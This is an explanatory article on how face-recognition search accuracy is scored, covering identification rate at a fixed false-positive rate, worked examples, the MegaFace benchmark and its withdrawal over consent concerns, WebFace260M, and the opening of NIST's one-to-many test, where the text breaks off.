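# Identification rate at a fixed false-positive rate: how face-recognition search is scored

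## How a face search is scored: definitions and a worked example

Identification rate at a fixed false-positive rate measures how well face-recognition software searches a database of faces. The software compares one photograph with those in the database and either returns a matching person or reports that the person is not there. It can miss somebody who is in the database, or it can return somebody when the person in the photograph is not in the database, which is a false positive. The tester sets the false-positive rate in advance, such as one search in a hundred, and the identification rate is the share of people in the database whom the software finds at that setting. A typical result is "90% at a false-positive rate of 1%".

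Academic researchers and government laboratories publish results in this form or as the share of people missed. They use the same few terms. The probe is the photograph the software searches with, and the gallery is the database it searches. Police call the gallery a watchlist when it holds people they are looking for. To enrol someone is to add their photograph to the gallery. A search is mated if the person in the probe is in the gallery, and non-mated if not.

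### From two photographs to a similarity score

Scoring a face search depends on comparing two face images, and the software must first turn each image into numbers. *The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual three steps. Detection finds the face in the picture, alignment turns and crops it to a standard view, and a deep neural network converts the aligned face into a list of numbers called a feature vector (also called an embedding or a template). Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

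A common way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of the vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Real face vectors contain many more numbers. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (Vareto, Linghu and colleagues, 2023) uses two networks, ArcFace, which produces 512 numbers per face, and VGGFace2, which produces 2,048. The result of the comparison is the similarity score, and a higher score means the two faces are more alike.

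The score has no fixed unit. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, who works on face-recognition testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes four programs that compared photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 program from Idemia gave a score of 6803.72 and a 2025 program from Paravision gave 0.4118, and both were strong matches. A 2014 program from Cogent gave 2521 and a 2014 program from NEC gave 0.562, and both failed, although NEC's score was higher than Paravision's. Fewer than one pair of different people in two million reach the score that either recent program gave, compared with about one pair in 500 for NEC's and nearly half of all pairs for Cogent's. Interpreting a score therefore requires measuring how pairs of different people score on the same program.

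### One comparison, closed-set search and open-set search

The simplest use of a score is verification, a single comparison between a face and the identity the person claims, as when a phone unlocks. The system owner sets a threshold, and a score above it counts as a match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that do not score above it.

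Identification starts without a claimed identity, so the software may have to compare the probe with everybody in the gallery. In *Found a good match*, a study of iris recognition that uses the terms of the international standard for biometric testing, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018) distinguish closed-set from open-set identification. In a closed-set search, the person is certain to be in the gallery, and the software only has to find which entry is theirs. In an open-set search, the person may be absent, so the software must also be able to report that there is no match.

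Closed-set searches are rare outside laboratories. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a NIST report on one-to-many search, gives two exceptions. One is a cruise ship, where every passenger is enrolled and each search should return exactly one of them. The other is identifying dental records after an air crash. By contrast, a police force searches for people it is arresting for the first time, and a visa office handles first-time applicants.

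Some face in the gallery always has the highest score, even when the probe shows a stranger. A closed-set search can safely return that face, but an open-set search can do so only if the score meets a threshold. Grother's slides show a candidate list of eight faces with scores running from 3.142 and 2.998 down to 0.016. An investigator with enough time can look at all eight. A threshold of 3.0 cuts the list to the face at 3.142, and the system can act on it without human review, a mode Grother calls "lights out". In a non-mated search, a threshold will usually reduce the list from eight wrong faces to none.

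### The rates as formulas

Three settings determine the outcome of a search. N is the size of the gallery, T is the threshold, and R is the number of top-ranked candidates that count. The error rate for strangers in a search is the false positive identification rate:

FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return anyone above T ÷ all non-mated searches

The identification rate, or true positive identification rate, comes from the mated searches alone:

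TPIR(N, R, T) = mated searches that return the right person within the top R and above T ÷ all mated searches

Its complement is the miss rate, the false negative identification rate:

FNIR(N, R, T) = 1 − TPIR(N, R, T)

The rank-1 rate is the identification rate with one permitted candidate and no threshold:

Rank-1 rate = TPIR(N, 1, 0)

For a single comparison, where no gallery is involved, the corresponding false-positive measure is:

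FMR(T) = different-person comparisons above T ÷ all different-person comparisons

Many machine-learning papers call the FMR the false-positive rate (FPR) or the false acceptance rate (FAR), which makes it easy to confuse with the FPIR. Unlike the FPIR, the FMR is a fraction of comparisons, and one search in a gallery of 1,000 people makes 1,000 comparisons.

A non-mated search counts once in the FPIR however many wrong people it returns, so only its top score matters. Grother and colleagues use a separate measure, selectivity, for the average number of wrong candidates per search, which determines how much work falls on the staff who check them. A mated search that returns the wrong person counts as a miss and does not enter the FPIR, even though an innocent person may come under suspicion. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer noticed that the standard had no name for this error and added one, the enrolled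 false positive identification rate.

When the software cannot process a photograph, Grother and colleagues count a mated search as a miss and a non-mated search as correctly returning nobody. Suppose the software fails on 5% of photographs, misses 10% of the people in the remaining mated searches, and wrongly returns somebody in 1% of the remaining non-mated ones. Its overall FNIR is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%, and its overall FPIR is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%. Failing to process difficult photographs thus lowers the false-positive rate slightly but raises the miss rate. If the tester left the failures out, the program would look better than it is.

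NIST reports miss rates where others report identification rates because, as Grother and colleagues explain, a fall in the identification rate from 98.5% to 97% looks slight but doubles the number of people missed, and so the consequences. NIST also counts a score at or above the threshold as a match, while the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation by Britain's measurement institute for the Home Office, counts only a score above it. This difference hardly matters with millions of finely graded scores, but it can decide the result of a small test, as the first worked example below shows.

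### Why the rate needs its false-positive rate and gallery size

Lowering the threshold can raise the identification rate, but it can also raise the FPIR. At a threshold of zero, the software returns a candidate for every probe, so the identification rate reaches its maximum and every non-mated search ends in a false positive. The National Physical Laboratory measured this tradeoff for a Cognitec program, using the same photographs at each threshold and a gallery of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.90, the program found 91.9% of the people who were in the gallery and returned no candidates in the non-mated searches. At 0.80 it found 99.0%, with an FPIR of 2.7%, and at 0.70 it found 99.8%, with an FPIR of 32.6%.

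The rate falls more steeply in some tests than in others when the tester tightens the FPIR. The table gives results from Vareto and colleagues for ArcFace on two public collections, UCCS (surveillance photographs of students on a campus) and IJB-C (where most probes are low-resolution stills or blurred video frames). The last row comes from *Additional Baseline Metrics for the paper "Extended YouTube Faces"*, in which Ferrari, Berretti and Del Bimbo (2019) used video clips to search a gallery of 223 people.

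| Test | No effective threshold | FPIR 10% | FPIR 1% | FPIR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace on UCCS | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 35.1% |
| ArcFace on IJB-C | 90.3% | 88.5% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
| VggFace on Extended YouTube Faces | 84.6% | 68.2% | 44.8% | 26.9% |

A reader who saw only the first column would take these for strong results. At an FPIR of one in a thousand, the same software missed more than 60% of the people it should have found. (The networks are several years old, and current ones do much better; the shape of the decline is the point here.)

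Lowering the FPIR can also change which system scores higher. On IJB-C, Vareto and colleagues compared plain VGGFace2 vectors with vectors passed through a small extra network trained on the gallery. With no effective threshold, the plain vectors had the higher identification rate, 72.4% against 68.1%. At an FPIR of 0.1%, the extra network did better, with 22.3% against 14.1%. Testers therefore often plot the identification or miss rate against the FPIR, and a figure such as "77.2% at 1%" is one point on that curve.

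Which point matters depends on who has to deal with the false positives. Grother and colleagues describe a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough staff to review ten cases an hour. It might set its threshold for an FPIR of 0.024, which would send reviewers 240 innocent applications a day, or 24 hours of work. Detectives with one photograph from a bank robbery can search with no threshold. A camera system that scans large crowds for a few wanted people needs a very low FPIR because nearly all its searches are non-mated.

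The gallery size belongs in the statement for a similar reason. Every additional person in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. An FPIR of 1% is therefore much easier to achieve with a gallery of 1,000 than with a gallery of a million, and an identification rate measured on the small gallery is a poor guide to the rate on the large one.

### Worked example: scoring pairs

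Machine-learning code often computes a simplified version of the measure that involves no search. It tests separately whether each pair of photographs shows the same person, and reports the share of same-person pairs that score above a threshold. This is a verification score, though programmers commonly call it the identification rate at a fixed FPR.

The example has four people with three photographs each, and 1,000 distractors, each a photograph of a different, unrelated person. Each person's three photographs make three pairs, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 same-person pairs. The 12 photographs make 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs, and the remaining 54 are different-person pairs. Pairing each of the 12 photographs with each distractor adds 12,000 more. The code leaves out the 499,500 pairs in which both photographs are distractors, so the total is 12,054 different-person pairs.

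The tester now picks a target FMR, here 0.001. Since 0.001 × 12,054 = 12.054, the target allows at most 12 errors. The code sorts the 12,054 different-person scores from highest to lowest and takes the 13th-highest as the threshold. If there are no ties, 12 of these scores lie strictly above the threshold, and the measured FMR is 12 ÷ 12,054, or about 0.000996, just under the target. Ties at the threshold can make it lower.

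Suppose that the highest different-person scores are 0.71, 0.66, 0.64 and so on down to 0.50 in 13th place, and that the 12 same-person pairs score 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68, 0.63, 0.56, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.38. Nine of the 12 same-person pairs score strictly above the threshold of 0.50, so the identification rate is 75%. If the code also accepted scores equal to the threshold, the same-person pair at 0.50 would count and the rate would be 83%. But the 13th different-person pair would also be accepted, and 13 errors in 12,054 is a rate of 0.00108, which is above the target.

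The same scores give a different answer for each target. For the first row, suppose that the 121st-highest different-person score is 0.40.

| Target FMR | Errors allowed | Threshold | Same-person pairs above it | Identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 120 | 121st-highest score, 0.40 | 11 of 12 | 91.7% |
| 0.001 | 12 | 13th-highest score, 0.50 | 9 of 12 | 75.0% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2nd-highest score, 0.66 | 7 of 12 | 58.3% |
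| 0.00001 | 0 | highest score, 0.71 | 6 of 12 | 50.0% |
| 0.000001 | 0 | highest score, 0.71 | 6 of 12 | 50.0% |

The last two rows are identical, and any rows below them would be too. One error in 12,054 pairs is a rate of about 0.000083, the smallest rate above zero that this data can show. For any lower target, the code allows no errors, sets the threshold at the highest different-person score and prints the same 50%. It prints that figure beside "FMR = 0.000001" without warning, although this data cannot distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in 20,000. Even if none of the 12,054 pairs exceeds the threshold, the true FMR could be as high as about 1 in 4,000, the usual 95% upper bound. To allow a single error at a target of one in a million, the tester would need about 83,300 distractors.

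That estimate is also generous because it treats the pairs as independent, when all 12,000 distractor pairs involve the same 12 photographs of four people. If one of the four resembles a distractor, that may produce three high scores at once and use up a quarter of the allowed false positives.

The identification rate is coarser still. With 12 same-person pairs, it can take only 13 values, 8.3 percentage points apart. One blurred photograph can spoil two of a person's three pairs and lower the rate by 16.7 points. Making the rate finer requires more people or more photographs of them; adding distractors does not help.

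### Worked example: scoring searches

The search-based version follows the definitions of FPIR and TPIR directly. Ferrari and colleagues describe first choosing the threshold on searches for people who are not in the gallery, so that the FPIR stays below the fixed rate, and then applying it to searches for people who are in it.

Suppose a test has a gallery of 1,000 people, 500 non-mated searches, 200 mated searches and a target FPIR of 1%. Each non-mated search compares its probe with all 1,000 faces, and the tester keeps only the highest score. One per cent of 500 is five, so five of these searches may return somebody, and the tester sets the threshold at the sixth-highest of the 500 top scores. If the six highest are 0.78, 0.71, 0.69, 0.65, 0.63 and 0.62, the threshold is 0.62, and the five searches that scored above it are the permitted false positives.

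Suppose the right person comes first in 190 of the 200 mated searches, a rank-1 rate of 95%. In 24 of those 190, the right person's score is 0.62 or lower, so the software returns no one. That leaves 166 successes, so the identification rate at an FPIR of 1% is 166 ÷ 200, or 83%, and the FNIR is 17%. If the wrong face scores above 0.62 in three of the ten searches where someone else comes first, the software returns three wrong people, and each counts as an ordinary miss. If the tester allowed the top five candidates instead of one, some of the ten might become successes, provided the right person also scored above 0.62.

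Large evaluations repeat this scoring over many probes and many thresholds. At a threshold of 4.0, for instance, NIST records a miss unless the candidate list contains the right identity with a score of 4.0 or higher. Readers can then look up the miss rate at the FPIR that interests them.

As in the pair example, the number of searches limits how low an FPIR a test can measure. With 500 non-mated searches, the smallest FPIR above zero is 1 in 500, or 0.2%. Even the 1% figure is imprecise. When a tester sets the threshold at the sixth-highest of 500 scores, the true FPIR at that threshold can plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.3%. Vareto and colleagues had roughly 9,300 probes from a collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild. Fewer than ten images would have determined the threshold at an FPIR below 0.001, so they left that part of the curve out of their charts. Grother and colleagues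 ran 331,254 non-mated searches, so an observed FPIR of 0.001 meant a true one below 0.00115 with 99% confidence.

These margins assume that each search shows a different person. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 non-mated searches with photographs of only 401 volunteers, and it put the standard error of its 2.7% FPIR at 0.5 percentage points. The standard error would have been about half that if the searches had been independent, because repeated photographs of one person provide much less information than photographs of different people.

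### From comparisons to searches

The two versions of the score connect through the number of comparisons in a search. Take a non-mated search in a gallery of N people. Each comparison pairs the probe with a stranger and exceeds the threshold with a probability equal to the FMR, so it stays at or below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N stay below is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The search returns somebody in every other case:

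FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, this is almost exactly N × FMR, so doubling the gallery doubles the FPIR. Grother and colleagues give both formulas.

With an FMR of 0.001 and a gallery of 1,000, the formula gives 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.632, so about 63% of searches for people who are not in the gallery would return at least one candidate. These searches would return one wrong candidate on average (1,000 × 0.001), but some would return two or three, and about 37% would return none.

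| FMR | Gallery of 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An error rate that is low enough for one comparison can therefore be too high for a search. The 75% in the pair example came with an FMR of 0.001, at a threshold of 0.50. Searching a gallery of 1,000 strangers at that threshold would produce a false positive in nearly two searches out of three. To reach an FPIR of 1% in that gallery, the FMR has to fall to about 1 in 100,000, which is too low to measure with the 12,054 pairs. Apple puts the FMR of Face ID, its phone unlocking system, at about one in a million. That is low enough for a phone with one owner, but a search of a million people at the same FMR would return a stranger 63% of the time.

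The formula can also be used to calculate the FMR from the FPIR. One point on Grother and colleagues' curve has a gallery of 12 million people and an FPIR of 0.0025, or 828 false positives in 331,201 searches. Those searches involved nearly four trillion comparisons, so the FMR was 828 divided by four trillion, about one in five billion. Academic test collections have too few pairs to set a threshold for such a low rate.

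Ferrari and colleagues published both kinds of score for the same network and the same gallery of 223 people, which allows a rough check of the formula. At an FMR of 0.001, 72.7% of same-person comparisons succeeded, while at an FPIR of 0.001 the identification rate was 26.9%. By the formula, an FMR of 0.001 with 223 people gives an FPIR of 20%. The published identification rate at an FPIR of 10% is 68.2%, so 72.7% at 20% fits well. An FMR of 0.0001 gives an FPIR of 2.2%, and the 54.7% success rate there lies between the published identification rates at 1% and 10%.

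The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which is an idealisation. A stranger with a common type of face, or a very blurred probe, may score high against many enrolled people at once. The false matches are then concentrated in a few searches, and the FPIR is lower than the formula predicts from the same FMR. As an extreme example, if a tenth of all searches returned ten wrong candidates each and the rest returned none, the average would still be one per search, but the FPIR would be 10% instead of 63%. Some programs also adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, so the formula no longer applies to them. Only a test on a large gallery can therefore show how a given system performs at that size.

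### Two jobs for a distractor

Test descriptions often mention distractors (called fillers in British reports) without explaining their role. Distractors can have either of two roles, one that makes the test harder and one that makes it easier.

Each distractor in the gallery makes the search harder because it adds a comparison. In a mated search, it may push the right person out of first place, and in a non-mated search, it creates another chance of a false positive. If 9,000 distractors join a gallery of 1,000 and the threshold stays the same, an FPIR of 1% becomes about 9.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the tester has to raise the threshold, which lowers the identification rate. If the software simply compares the probe with each face in turn, the right person's score does not change, but it may now fall below the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory added about 180,000 police custody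 photographs as distractors to the reference images of its 401 volunteers.

A distractor can also serve as the unknown person. Its photograph is then a probe, or one side of a different-person pair, and its scores help to set the threshold. Adding distractors of this sort makes the threshold more precise but doesn't make the test harder. With 10,000 distractors, the pair example would have 120,054 different-person pairs and 120 allowed errors, so the threshold would be the 121st-highest score. On average, that score is about the same as the 13th-highest of 12,054, so the identification rate should hardly change. In Ferrari and colleagues' open-set test, 926 people who were missing from the gallery served as the unknown people.

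The academic MegaFace benchmark filled its gallery with distractors but ran only mated searches, so it produced no FPIR. Grother and colleagues call this bad practice, partly because developers who know the right person is always present can tune their software to always return somebody.

When distractors do set the threshold, the choice of distractors matters. In the UCCS tests, Vareto and colleagues used a protocol in which background patches that the face detector had mistaken for faces also counted as unknown people. How easily the software rejects background is a poor guide to how it treats a stranger's face. The National Physical Laboratory was stricter, using photographs of the same volunteers for its non-mated searches and removing each volunteer's own reference image from the gallery. The known and unknown probes therefore came from the same people in much the same conditions. Even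 so, the laboratory warned that scores shift with image quality and that a police force may have to tune the threshold to the photographs it searches with.

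## MegaFace: one million distractors in the gallery

By 2015, face-recognition software was close to the maximum score on the test most researchers relied on, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which uses about 13,000 news photographs of some 5,000 people. The standard version gives a program 6,000 pairs of photographs and measures how often it correctly decides whether both show the same person. Eleven methods had scored above 99% within a year, and the best had reached 99.77%. A perfect program would score 99.9%, because five pairs are mislabeled.

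A group at the University of Washington suspected that the old test was too small. In *MegaFace*, Miller, Brossard and colleagues (2015) noted that face recognition had failed in the police search for the Boston marathon bomber, and they set out to measure how programs with near-perfect scores on the old test would do in a search among a million people. The best programs had earned those scores at an FMR of 1% to 5%. At 1%, a search of a million faces would return about 10,000 wrong ones. The group opened the benchmark to outside developers in September 2015, and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues presented the first results at a conference in 2016, in *The MegaFace Benchmark*.

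### The photographs

The distractors came from a research collection of 100 million Flickr photographs and videos that Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site, released in 2014. To include as many different people as possible, the Washington group went through about 500,000 accounts, taking one photograph with a sufficiently large face from each before returning for a second. When a photograph showed several people, the group kept all the faces, since two faces in one picture almost always belong to different people. After the group removed blurry faces and false detections, 1,027,060 photographs remained, which it judged to show at least 690,572 different people.

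The probes came from two older collections. FaceScrub has about 100,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, from which the group drew 80 people with 50 photographs each. FG-NET has 975 photographs of 82 people at different ages, in some cases more than 40 years apart.

### The protocol

For an actor with 50 photographs, the group added one to a gallery of distractors and searched that gallery with each of the other 49. It then replaced the enrolled photograph with another and repeated the searches, until it had enrolled all 50 in turn. That makes 2,450 searches for one actor and 196,000 for all 80.

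In each search, the program ranked the whole gallery by how close each face's feature vector was to the probe's. The group reported the rank-1 rate and the rank-10 rate, which is the share of searches that placed the actor's photograph among the first ten. It repeated the test with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 distractors, drawing three random sets at each size so that no single draw decided the result.

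The benchmark also has a verification score, which involves no ranking. The group compared each of the 4,000 FaceScrub probes with each of the million distractors, which gives four billion different-person pairs. The calculation follows the pairs example in the previous section, except that an FMR of one in a million allows 4,000 false matches. Researchers usually report the result as "TAR at FAR 10⁻⁶" (true accept rate at a false accept rate of one in a million). Four billion pairs are plenty for measuring so low a rate, although the probes show only 80 celebrities.

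### The results of 2015 and 2016

With ten distractors, the leading programs all scored above 95% at rank 1 on FaceScrub. With a million, they had spread out between 34% and 73%. Two simple baseline methods, which had done reasonably well on the old test, fell below 10%. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues gave these rank-1 rates for a million distractors:

| Program | Photographs used in training | FaceScrub | FG-NET |
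|---|---|---|---|
| Google FaceNet | over 500 million | 70.5% | 74.6% |
| NTechLAB, large model | 18.4 million | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| Faceall (Beijing), better version on FaceScrub | 839,000 | 64.8% | 25.0% |
| Barebones | 365,000 | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| NTechLAB, small model | 494,000 | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The most widely repeated figure was 75% for FaceNet, and it has two origins. In the 2015 version of the study, FaceNet scored 75% on the FaceScrub celebrities. In the 2016 version, a newer FaceNet scored 70.5% on them, and the 75% that the University of Washington publicised that year matches its score on FG-NET. NTechLAB, a Russian company, led on FaceScrub by less than three points in a test of 80 people, which is weak evidence that its program was better. The gap on FG-NET is far too wide to leave the same doubt. Most programs failed badly when the two photographs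 showed a person at different ages, and children were harder to match than adults.

More training data generally helped, but Google trained on about 27 times as many photographs as NTechLAB's large model used and did slightly worse on FaceScrub. The university launched a second challenge to separate the quality of a method from the size of its training set. In *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) gave every entrant the same photographs of about 672,000 people for training and tested the entries against a new set of a million distractors.

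Miller and colleagues also tested how well people do the search. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to compare faces, with 10,000 distractors in the gallery. The right face came first only 23.9% of the time but was among the first ten 91% of the time. The workers saw a few faces at a time and earned about a cent a page, so the results measure quick pooled judgments and probably not what a trained examiner could do.

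### Why rank-1 falls when the probes stay the same

Nothing about the actor's two photographs changes when the gallery grows, and neither does the score between them. What changes is the number of strangers who might beat that score. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen distractor looks more like the probe than the actor's own enrolled photograph does. If the distractors are independent, the actor stays in first place with this probability:

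P(rank 1) = (1 − p)^N

This is the formula that links FMR to FPIR, with the right person's score in place of the threshold. A test's rank-1 rate is the average of this quantity over all searches, and p differs greatly between them. A search that matches two clear portraits taken a month apart may have a p of one in billions, while a search with a blurred profile may have a p of one in a thousand.

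| Chance that one distractor beats the right face | 10 distractors | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 36.8% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The three rows are almost the same in the first column, which is why programs of very different quality looked alike on small tests. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues found that small tests also hid the effect of head pose. With 1,000 distractors, a strong program matched most poses about equally well, but with a million it did clearly better when both photographs showed the face from a similar angle.

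The verification score, by contrast, barely changed as the group added distractors, because its threshold depends on the share of comparisons allowed to be wrong, not on the number.

The kind of distractor matters as well as the number. When Miller and colleagues used only distractors who faced the camera, one baseline method lost about five percentage points at rank 1, probably because the celebrities in the probes mostly faced the camera too. FaceNet showed no significant difference.

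### Label errors and the "refined" lists

Wrong labels in the dataset caused some of the fall. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) noticed that their network scored 96.98% on MegaFace verification at an FMR of one in a million but only 81.03% at rank 1 among a million distractors. The two tasks should be about equally hard, since both require a matching pair to score higher than roughly 999,999 in a million non-matching pairs. The team checked the whole dataset by hand, found many wrongly labelled faces, and scored the networks again on corrected lists.

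| Network and training set | Rank-1, original lists | Rank-1, refined lists | Verification, original | Verification, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 0.5 million photographs | 77.50% | 91.75% | 92.34% | 93.69% |
| ArcFace, 5.8 million | 81.03% | 98.35% | 96.98% | 98.48% |
| CosFace, 5.8 million | 80.56% | 97.91% | 96.56% | 97.91% |

Cleaning the test removed about nine in ten of the recorded rank-1 errors for ArcFace with the larger training set. Deng and colleagues had a stake in the result, because their own method competed on the test they were cleaning. But the rival method, CosFace, gained just as much from the cleaning.

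Bad labels hurt rank-1 much more than verification. If one photograph of an actor slips in among the million distractors, it forms 50 pairs with his 50 probes, and the code wrongly counts them as different-person pairs. They use up 50 of the 4,000 permitted errors, which hardly shifts the threshold. In the rank-1 test, however, the stray photograph is ranked against the enrolled one in all 2,450 of the actor's searches. Because both are photographs of him, the stray should rank higher about half the time, however good the program is. It is also far more likely to be in the gallery of a million than in a random sample of 10,000, so it makes the measured rank-1 rate fall more steeply as the gallery grows.

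The 2016 FaceScrub results therefore understate how accurate the programs were. FaceNet scored 70.5% on lists where a much stronger network later scored only 81%. Determining how much of the missing 29.5 points came from FaceNet's own errors would require running it again on the refined lists.

Other researchers adopted the cleaning. *Contraction Mapping of Feature Norms for Classifier Learning on the Data* (2020), for instance, left out the distractors that overlapped with the probe set, as Deng and colleagues had done. Scores then rose gradually towards 100%. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 98.71% for a method called CurricularFace and 99.13% for one called PPRN. Comparing these with the 2016 figures would overstate progress, because the change of lists alone raised a good network's score by 17 points.

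### What a rank-1 rate of 99% leaves out

MegaFace ran only mated searches, so it never tested whether a program could return nobody. Rank-1 compares scores only within a single search, while a threshold has to work across all of them. Suppose that in one search the right person scores 0.45 and the best distractor 0.40, and that in another the right person scores 0.75 and the best distractor 0.60. Both are rank-1 successes, so the rate is 100%. If the two right people are removed from the gallery, returning nobody in either search requires a threshold of 0.60. At that threshold the program misses the first person when he is put back, so the identification rate with no false positives is 50%.

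The verification score uses a threshold, but an FMR of one in a million is loose for a gallery this large. An FPIR of 1% would require an FMR of about one in 100 million. The Washington group published only rank-based and pairwise scores, but it could have computed an open-set score from comparisons it had already made. It could have taken the best distractor score for each of the 4,000 probes, set the threshold at the 41st-highest of these, and counted the correct matches that scored above it.

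Deng and colleagues also reported results on DeepGlint's Trillion-Pairs test, which, unlike MegaFace, fixes a false-positive rate for identification. It uses 274,000 photographs of people from Labeled Faces in the Wild to search a gallery of 1.58 million Flickr images. The ArcFace network trained on the larger dataset, which reached 98.35% at rank 1 on the refined MegaFace lists, identified 80.97% on Trillion-Pairs at a false-positive rate of 0.001. This is presumably a rate per search, because at 0.001 per comparison each search would return about 1,580 strangers and the score should have been much higher. The two tests use different probes, so the threshold may not account for the whole 17-point difference.

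### The Flickr photographs and the withdrawal

The people pictured in the gallery did not know they were in it. In 2019 the New York Times article *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* traced photographs in MegaFace back to the Flickr accounts they came from, and found parents whose children's pictures were in the collection. The photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which govern how others may use a picture but do not record whether the people in it agreed to have their faces analysed.

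Yahoo had distributed links, so a photograph would drop out of its collection if the owner deleted it. The Washington group downloaded the images and distributed copies, which removed that safeguard. The group's terms limited users to non-commercial research and education. Adam Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace Dataset*, found that 69% of 3.3 million photographs in the later training set had licences that prohibited commercial use. Those who asked to download the data included Europol, Huawei and the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face search to the police.

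The legal dispute concerned a 2008 Illinois law that forbids private entities to collect a scan of someone's face without consent and lets people claim $1,000 per use, or $5,000 if the use was reckless. The newspaper gave two estimates of the number of Illinois residents in the data, 6,000 and 13,000, and lawyers it consulted thought the combined liability could exceed a billion dollars. The university replied that all uses of the photographs were lawful and that the Illinois law did not apply to it because it was a public institution. The second defence would not cover the companies that had used the data. Amazon said its use complied with the law but declined to explain how.

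In June 2020 the university stopped distributing MegaFace, saying that the challenge was over and the platform was too burdensome to maintain. By then the dataset had been downloaded more than 6,000 times, according to Biometric Update's *online tool exposes whether face biometrics have been trained with your photos*. Copies remain in use. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of methods for disguising faces, lists MegaFace among its source datasets.

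### WebFace260M

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022), from Tsinghua University, the company XForwardAI and Imperial College London, produced the largest public successor. In *WebFace260M*, they described the existing tests, including MegaFace, as almost saturated. They listed four million celebrities, downloaded 260 million photographs of them through a search engine, and automatically reduced these to 42 million cleaner photographs of two million people.

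This is mainly a training set, and cleaning it was a large part of the work, for good reason. In *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) had found wrong identities and many near-duplicates, often frames from one video, in the training photographs from the second MegaFace challenge. A network trained on a cleaned subset 32% as large did about as well as one trained on the full set.

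The test that comes with WebFace260M adds a time limit of 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds, to imitate a phone, a local computer and a cloud server. Its score is the false non-match rate at an FMR of one in 100,000. With the same network design, training on the 42 million photographs instead of ArcFace's 5.8 million cut that rate from 9.88% to 2.98%, and from 69.56% to 42.97% on people wearing masks. These scores are again for single comparisons, and at that FMR nearly every search of a gallery the size of MegaFace's would return a stranger.

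## The NIST one-to-many test: galleries of up to 12 million people

Unlike MegaFace, NIST's one-to-many test includes non-mated searches as well as mated ones, and it sets a threshold. Its largest gallery holds 12 million people. NIST has scored open-set searches since 2002, and the test in its present form opened in February 2018. It was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia asserts top results for biometric performance across modalities in NIST tests*, NIST split the programme that August into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers recognition, and a separate programme for other kinds of image analysis.

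### The programs and the photographs

Most entrants are companies, and a few are universities. Entry is free and open to developers in any country, but they must first show high accuracy in NIST's one-to-one test. They may submit one program every four months. Each developer sends a compiled library, and NIST runs it on its own computers without seeing how it works. Developers never see the test photographs, and NIST does not train or adjust the programs. The programs are research prototypes, so the software a police force has installed may be older or different. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) advised buyers to check whether their software predated the prototypes in the test.

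The main photographs are mugshots that US police took between 2002 and 2017. In the standard version of the test, NIST enrols one photograph per person and searches with a newer one from a different calendar year. It runs 154,549 mated searches and 331,254 non-mated ones, each for a different person, and repeats them with galleries of 640,000, 1.6 million, 3 million, 6 million and 12 million people.

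NIST uses four other kinds of photograph only as probes, against galleries of 1.6 million. Two come from the police and are either small, badly lit pictures from cheap webcams or side views taken in the same session as an ordinary mugshot. The other two come from US immigration, and NIST searches them against portraits from visa and similar applications. Border photographs show travellers in the inspection lane, often at an angle and against bright light. Kiosk photographs come from a machine that registered travellers use. Its camera sits above the touchscreen, so people are often looking down, and some tall travellers' faces are cut off.

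### Investigation and identification

NIST reports the miss rate, FNIR(N, R, T), in two modes, which differ in R and T.

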